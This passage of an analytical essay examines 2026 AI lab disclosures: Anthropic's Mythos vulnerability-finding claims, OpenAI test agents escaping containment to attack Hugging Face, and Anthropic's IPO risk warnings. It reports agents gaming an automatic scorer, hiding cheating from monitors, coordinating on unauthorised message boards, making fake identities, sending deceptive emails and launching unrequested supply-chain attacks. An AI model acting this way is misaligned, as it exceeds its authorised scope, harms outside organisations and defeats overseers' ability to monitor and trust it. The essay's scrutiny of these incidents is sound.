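Anthropic had published relevant figures in April. A standard tool can check whether a flaw that corrupts a program's memory really makes the program misbehave, and Carlini and colleagues said they had found no false alarms among such flaws in FFmpeg. Professional contractors had also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But these figures covered only the flaws that are easiest to confirm and a small sample of the rest.

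Anthropic gave broader figures in May, saying that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical, so more than a third were either false or less severe than the model had rated them. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical. That is still a very large number, but 62.4 per cent is much less flattering than the 89 per cent in April.

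These figures largely address Khlaaf's first complaint, though a month late. They don't address her second, because Anthropic did not run older tools on the same projects with the same budget. Her point about independent evaluation was also partly right. The British institute, Epoch AI's benchmark sources and the partners could examine the model or its results, but Anthropic decided who got access to the model.

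### Flaws that outsiders could not see

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their claims were "difficult to verify", because developers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws when Anthropic announced the model, and publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic usually reports a flaw to the developer first and publishes the details after a fix, or at most 135 days after the report.

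The company therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of its unpublished documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to produce a different file with the same code. When Anthropic later publishes a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then the hashes prove nothing, and the researchers themselves pointed out that the hidden files could be empty.

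In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), Schneier wrote that Anthropic was finding many real flaws, some of them dangerous, but that developers had patched almost none. He thought something in the data was "fishy" and objected to being told to "trust us". By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, and 827 more were waiting. Anthropic said that people could not keep up because somebody has to confirm each flaw, see whether a fix exists and write a report, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average.

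That explanation was reasonable in May but became harder to accept as the months passed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws attackers are using, has tracked it since the spring. His counts appear in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

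| Anthropic's figures as counted by Garrity | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Between the two counts, Anthropic claimed almost 12,000 more findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Outsiders could look up about a fifth of the claimed findings by November, up from a tenth in September. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports leaves 5,276 listed findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* called these real and unique, which probably overstates what anyone had checked. The same article reported that by 8 October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports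 to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk.

Anthropic also offered maintainers a tool that scans their projects and leaves them to sort the results. This increases the number of reports and moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers. Stenberg said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports about curl and examined 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. Anthropic by then claimed that 94.2 per cent of its assessed findings were real. Both figures can be correct, since curl is one very well-tested project among more than a thousand, and a security firm may accept a bug as real that a maintainer doesn't consider a vulnerability.

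The count of 217 fixes understates what the model achieved. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, so the ledger must leave out many repairs that partners made to their own software. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had not updated the ledger between May and September, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without Anthropic recording it. But for the open-source projects that Anthropic said it most wanted to protect, the public record in November showed many reports and few repairs.

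### Rivals, releases and the attacks that did not come

Anthropic had justified the restriction as a head start for defenders, but that head start looked short. On 30 April, three weeks after the announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and had beaten it on some hacking puzzles. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the promised lead was disappearing faster than expected.

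That comparison used the early version, and OpenAI was further behind the version that partners had. On Epoch AI's estimates, a developer on the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level around November, and one three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would reach it around August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute also tested, to selected customers in September. Anthropic had forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

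On the same day, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI rated modestly better at hacking, and offered the public Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails.

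The two statements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. A developer can make a model safe for the public by blocking almost everything that looks like hacking, and still lack safeguards precise enough to let legitimate security work through. Anthropic had said that this balance was the difficult part. But a company does not finish its safeguards in seven days, so Anthropic must have been fairly sure on 2 June that a guarded release was near, though its readers would have concluded that it was not.

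The wave of attacks that Anthropic feared had not arrived by November. VulnCheck identified 442 entries in the public register of software flaws as Anthropic's discoveries, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. Garrity considered this a sign that the findings were underwhelming, but a successful defence would look the same, since Project Glasswing was supposed to find flaws before attackers did. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentioned that Google had confirmed the first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit they had developed with AI, but did not connect it to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's own agents carried out the year's best-known AI-run break-in, at Hugging Face in July, during a test.

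Criminals could not use Mythos Preview, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence about how dangerous it was. GPT-5.5 is a better test because OpenAI sold it to everyone and no catastrophe followed, as sceptics told Epoch AI's readers. Its uneventful release shows that the early version of Mythos Preview was tolerable at its April level of ability, but it doesn't test the stronger version that partners had, which was better at exploits than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos family's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that making them widely available would force companies to repair flaws much faster.

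### What withholding the model cost Anthropic

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", joking about a $100 million bomb shelter. He meant that Anthropic had advertised a danger in order to sell protection from it. Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in credits before charging them, but free trials are a common way to win large customers, and the partners included some of the world's biggest buyers of software. The warning had also created demand for products like Claude Security, which Anthropic released that spring. It uses the company's public models to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs.

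Critics could also point to the timing, though the date alone is poor evidence of a motive. The announcement came seven months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected its first profit in the three months to June, the quarter of the announcement, with an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. But a company that grows this fast is always close to some financial event. Waiting would also have shortened the defenders' lead, since GPT-5.5 was nearly level with the early version within weeks.

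The restriction cost Anthropic the credits it gave away and the sales it gave up. The $100 million in credits was less than 1 per cent of the quarter's expected revenue, and supplying the computing behind them probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million. The lost sales are harder to estimate. Customers who could not buy Mythos Preview went on buying Opus, so Anthropic lost only the extra amount they would have spent. In the roughly two months before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic took in about $7.5 billion if revenue was steady. If a general release would have added 5 per cent to that, Anthropic gave up about $380 million. Payments from selected customers offset little of this loss, because the first $100 million of their use was free.

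The loss would be even smaller if Anthropic was short of chips, because serving Mythos Preview customers would then have meant serving fewer customers of its other models. The loss also has to be weighed against the value of the attention, since few product launches get governments, banks and the heads of security at large companies to study a model they cannot buy.

So the short delay offset more of the cost than selling to selected customers did. In the earlier example of two companies, the maker of a harmless model profited from withholding it whenever it could recover enough of its lost sales. Selling a guarded version after nine weeks recovers most of those sales. An observer in April who believed that Anthropic meant to keep the model off the market indefinitely would have taken the restriction as a costly signal, but by June it was a much weaker one.

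The delay did not visibly hurt the company's position either. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* found that Fable made rival models, including GPT-5.5, "feel small and dumb". The lasting burden falls on security professionals, whose legitimate questions look much like an attacker's. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for verifying them, with three tiers of access to its newest models, including Mythos 5.1, and looser filters for those who qualify. Project Glasswing's members moved into one of the tiers. Restricted access, which began in April as an emergency measure, had become a standard way of selling the model, with Anthropic deciding who may use its full hacking ability.

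## OpenAI's rogue agents and the "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra, 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The company said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

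OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for a person, in what was meant to be a closed test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic had been the main source of information about the 2025 espionage campaign, but this time the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion, stopped it and described it publicly before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

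OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, for sale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI test attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its own test agents were responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in some training |
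| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins selling Astra |
| 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |

### A confession that flatters the product

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It wrote that the incident implied the hacking skills seen in government tests also worked in the real world, and it encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. A customer could conclude that OpenAI's models had beaten a real company's defences and that a stronger one was on its way. A week later OpenAI clarified that the stronger model was a research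 prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April, called talk of rogue machines a "convenient framing" in an interview that the AI Now Institute summarised. She said it excused OpenAI from responsibility while presenting its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In her view, basic engineering would have prevented the incident.

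OpenAI's own findings support much of what she said about engineering. In July it had described the test environment as "highly isolated". By August it admitted that its monitoring had not alerted the staff running the test and that it might have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. But careless supervision doesn't make the models weak, because it took skill for the agents to find and use a software flaw that its maker did not know about.

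The events of that week also make it hard to believe that OpenAI welcomed the incident as publicity, because it first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, staff found evidence against OpenAI's own agents on 20 July, and the company took responsibility on 21 July.

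OpenAI also had much to lose by disclosing the incident. It had to admit that it could not contain its own test and had needed a week to notice, which would worry any business thinking of giving OpenAI's agents access to its files. Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI with questions, and in September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into the whole industry. OpenAI could still have described the incident in flattering terms. It had to say something once it had traced the attack, but it could decide how much of the announcement to devote to the models' abilities.

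Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a quotation for OpenAI's announcement that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", which is also an argument for the open models his company hosts. Hugging Face's account of the attack is useful because its interests differ from OpenAI's, and the two companies agree on who broke in. Its technical post-mortem, published in late July, contained code and evidence from its systems, whereas Forlini found little besides text and a timeline in OpenAI's.

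### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the answers to their test. The investigators found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as the test's designers intended. The agents then feared that the automatic scorer would notice and fail them,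 and most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents also tried to hide their cheating in the records of their work, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The incident is limited evidence about OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and the unreleased prototype for most of the rest. OpenAI had also let some of the models think for far longer than its customers' models can, and had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking. The agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given them. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how hard the instructions pushed the agents to succeed by any means, a question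 Summerfield and colleagues had raised about the blackmail test.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it set the terms of their investigation. They could study only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own inquiry. It also excluded the earlier message boards, which agents had been using since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry that begins after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the common concern that groups like METR may go easy on a developer to keep their access.

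Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did that week. But as Khlaaf complained, the restrictions mostly hid OpenAI's failures and not the agents' ingenuity, so a reader of the 91 pages learns much more about how clever the models were than about who should have stopped them. Still, OpenAI could have refused outsiders access, and as Platformer noted, no American law required it to publish this much.

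### Twenty-seven days from warning to sale

OpenAI first warned about Astra while the investigators were still at work. Axios reported this first, on 7 August, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical ability. Anthropic had applied the same standard to Opus 4.

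"Critical" is the level above "High" in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches it for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI dropped its earlier hedge, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws, but suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that too. With experts directing the assessment, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating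 system and built working attacks from them.

OpenAI deserves credit for the admission about ExploitBench, because the perfect score alone would have made a better headline. But the evidence it described is narrower than its definition of Critical. The first route to that rating requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI gave details of only one browser and one operating system. It may have had more evidence that it did not publish. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which OpenAI calls a safety partner, also reported what it called a sharp increase in ability, measured on real software with no planted flaws. Outsiders therefore had some support for the view that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but OpenAI alone decided that this amounted to Critical.

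OpenAI began selling Astra two days after the rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI sold Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

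The two-day gap is as weak a sign of marketing as the launch-day timing of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, and OpenAI had given its first warning almost four weeks earlier. The 1 September post is stronger evidence because it told readers in a single document that Astra could break into well-protected systems, that it was "our most aligned model to date" and that customers could have it soon. A very powerful model that follows instructions would appeal strongly to buyers.

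The restriction on sales was also mild. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, planned wider access for defenders later, and sold everything else. According to Willison (2026), Astra cost the same as Anthropic's Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI gave up the sales it would have made to security professionals and whatever it lost during the delay.

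### The pause

Stopping work on new models cost OpenAI more. After the break-in, the company halted some work in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored.

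OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, and outsiders could not check how much work had stopped. It restarted the large run on 28 August, before it rated Astra. The pause also reveals less about Astra than about the state of OpenAI's laboratory. After its agents attacked another organisation, OpenAI would have had to repair its test environments even if its next model had no new abilities. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the July incident seriously, which weakens the idea that its confession was for show.

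On launch day OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra's chain of thought revealed less in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, a decline OpenAI called serious. A developer that disclosed dangers only to show off its product's abilities would have left this one out, because it gives customers a reason to trust the product less.

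### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI had based its claim about Astra's good behaviour partly on a test modelled on the July incident. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking exam and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a larger simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and similar credentials.

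On 28 September the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a result that pointed the other way. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. The models had not been asked to carry out such attacks and did not have permission to touch the victims. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. The institute used a pre-release version of Astra, switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking and ran everything in simulation.

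| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked planted targets near its task | 56% | 0% | Not blocking |
| AI Security Institute: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | Hacking filters off |

Since neither test let the usual filters stop the models, the ranking probably changed because of the scenarios. OpenAI had copied an incident it had just studied closely, and it had put particular effort into training Astra to respect restrictions. Astra may have learned to behave in situations like that one without learning the general rule, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did after training on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test. A more capable model will also finish more of the attacks it starts, so some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may come from greater skill rather than a greater inclination to misbehave.

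The 29.2 per cent figure undercuts OpenAI's description of Astra as "our most aligned model to date", though it does not predict how Astra will behave for customers, who use a version with the filters on and seldom put it in a staged hacking exercise. Independent testers had broadly supported OpenAI's alarming claim that Astra was a much better hacker, but a public body found a serious exception to its reassuring claim about alignment.

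The same day, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, and Reuters repeated, that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had a similar fault and did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the strongest evidence in the episode that OpenAI acted on its fears. It held back a finished model over disobedience, which does not attract customers. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue the newer model would have brought in.

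### What the developers told, and when

The time between an incident and its disclosure includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to decide to disclose it. Slow detection points to poor monitoring, and only a delay after detection is evidence that the developer wanted to conceal the incident.

OpenAI did well by this measure in the Hugging Face incident, taking about a week to notice the attack and a day to disclose it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky.

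OpenAI handled a smaller incident, which nobody had yet traced, much worse. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents used a nearly abandoned programming site as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, many of them tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which did not fully answer the accusation about executives. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, and said it would publish a framework.

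After the July break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. In its 28 July update, OpenAI had said it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack, which could be true and still leave out the wiki. If OpenAI wanted to use every misdeed by its agents as an advertisement, it did not do so with the wiki affair, which made the agents look sly and OpenAI negligent and involved no impressive hacking.

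OpenAI was also late in telling the Australian government about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A developer can sometimes justify not telling the public, for instance while somebody repairs a flaw. A delay in telling the organisation that runs the system is much harder to justify, because that organisation has to look for the damage. The delay alone does not show whether OpenAI was hiding the incident or handling it badly.

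Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It may have searched its records because of OpenAI's incident, or it may have waited until a competitor's admission made its own less shocking. The date its staff first learned of the break-ins would show which is true. Anthropic came forward itself, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta reported an incident in August, and PBS grouped both companies with OpenAI as developers whose agents had gone rogue. Google confirmed a case only after the press had reported it. That looks more like an attempt to avoid attention than Anthropic's or Meta's conduct does, though Google could also have first learned of the incident from a reporter.

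Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that models in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken 19 unauthorised actions, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails to real people. An Anthropic Mythos model took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" and said that its own design choices had contributed. The agents had open internet access and no explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI had no product to promote by publishing this, whereas a developer might have presented the same incident as proof of its models' power.

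Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered the OpenAI incidents. An American developer that stays silent about such an incident therefore usually breaks no rule. The European Union's stricter AI Act gives makers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when.

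## Anthropic's warnings before its share sale, 2026

Anthropic published some of its gravest warnings in the ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. It had already announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market (Anthropic, 2026). A prospectus describes a company to people who may buy its shares. From 1 June until trading began on 19 November, Anthropic's executives had shares to sell when they spoke about danger.

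### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

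Coxon said that developers understate their fears. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article that translated the thread at length, he said that many executives and senior researchers word their statements carefully to sound reasonable in the press, and admit their fears in private. He thought many at OpenAI kept building because they had not really absorbed the risk, while people at Anthropic understood it but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and so felt they had to develop the technology first.

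Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning, because staff must stay six months before they own any and he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still held shares in OpenAI. He could have gained a little from those if alarm about AI makes every AI company look more valuable, though he had just accused OpenAI by name. Someone who thought the danger was invented would have had little reason to quit two months before owning his shares, so the resignation is good evidence of what Coxon believed. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives believed, since they kept their shares.

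Coxon also conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, which someone trying to cause alarm would probably have left out. He was worried about what would come next, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent unless governments regulated more strongly or developers slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed the fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during tests.

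On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Its central argument, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), was that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability and developers used that time for alignment. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and pledged the same for OpenAI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

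### Did the alarm help to sell the shares?

Serazio was referring to Coxon's posts when he argued that a warning can also be an advertisement. The share sale meant Anthropic had to impress investors as well as customers. David Sacks had already accused the company of using fear to win favourable rules.

Going public gave each of Anthropic's seven co-founders a paper fortune of more than $20 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74. The founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 per cent of their shares.

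The timing of Amodei's essay has another explanation, though. A former employee had just accused Anthropic of irresponsibility in a widely read post, and the company needed to explain a recent break-in. A chief executive would have had to respond even if no sale was planned. Amodei had also been writing about AI risk before he founded Anthropic, so he did not invent the fear for investors, but the sale could still have affected when or how he expressed it in 2026.

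The essay also asked for limits that would bind Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company's central plan in the prospectus is to use its models to build better models, and that the company says it will lose to competitors if this plan fails. Anthropic had also taken on about $900 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a slowdown that reduced sales would leave Anthropic paying for computers it didn't need.

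Anthropic would bear that cost only if the slowdown happened. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and the company gives up nothing by making an offer that binds nobody until competitors accept it. A slowdown that covered everyone would also keep competitors from overtaking Anthropic. The promise to admit evaluators was the only part of the proposal that carried any risk for Anthropic that autumn, because evaluators may find something embarrassing.

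Investors' behaviour gives the suspicion little support. In early October some investors thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, more than twice the $965 billion at which it had raised money privately in May. Anthropic issued its September warnings between those dates, but it also grew rapidly over the summer, and its revenue for the first nine months of the year reached $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors cut their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. They seem to have been responding to the company's finances and the market. Nobody has measured how the warnings affected the valuation, and in June Axios' *Anthropic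 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public good might lead some investors to value it lower.

Anthropic's warnings continued after it had the money from its share sale, which suggests that they did not serve only the sale. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter controls on advanced AI, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. By then, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become until they can understand and monitor them better. But both companies still had a commercial motive, since Anthropic's founders could not sell most of their shares for up to a year and OpenAI hoped to list as early as 2027.

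### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. It is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, reports that the risk section takes up 69,800 of about 240,000 words. A fuller version, nearly 440 pages by Mint's count, lists 88 separate risks.

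Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. It says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. It also says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their aims (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The whole insurance industry, it warns, might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

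Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these risk disclosures the wildest in the history of share sales and compared their length with that of other technology companies' disclosures.

| Company | Words on risk in its prospectus | Compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | 100% |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 | 72% |
| Meta | 15,600 | 22% |

Quantinuum is the most useful comparison. It makes quantum computers, which are not seen as an extinction risk, yet it wrote almost three quarters as much about risks as Anthropic did. Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, so its much shorter list may reflect lawyers' habits at the time as much as the company itself. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

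Mowshowitz read the relevant parts closely and reached the opposite view from Mills. He found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both readings are reasonable, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, which a reader would not guess from the prospectus's phrase "could pose".

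The document also makes Anthropic's response to the danger a selling point, describing the company as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company" to AI risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the document suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the problem. An investor who accepts both the danger and Anthropic's advantage in dealing with it has a reason to buy its shares over a competitor's.

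### What securities law rewards

The list is long because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Under that section, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates a material fact or leaves out one that readers needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The buyers do not have to show that the company meant to mislead them. If they win, they recover roughly the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares were worth when they sued. The company can reduce the damages by showing that the price fell for some other reason.

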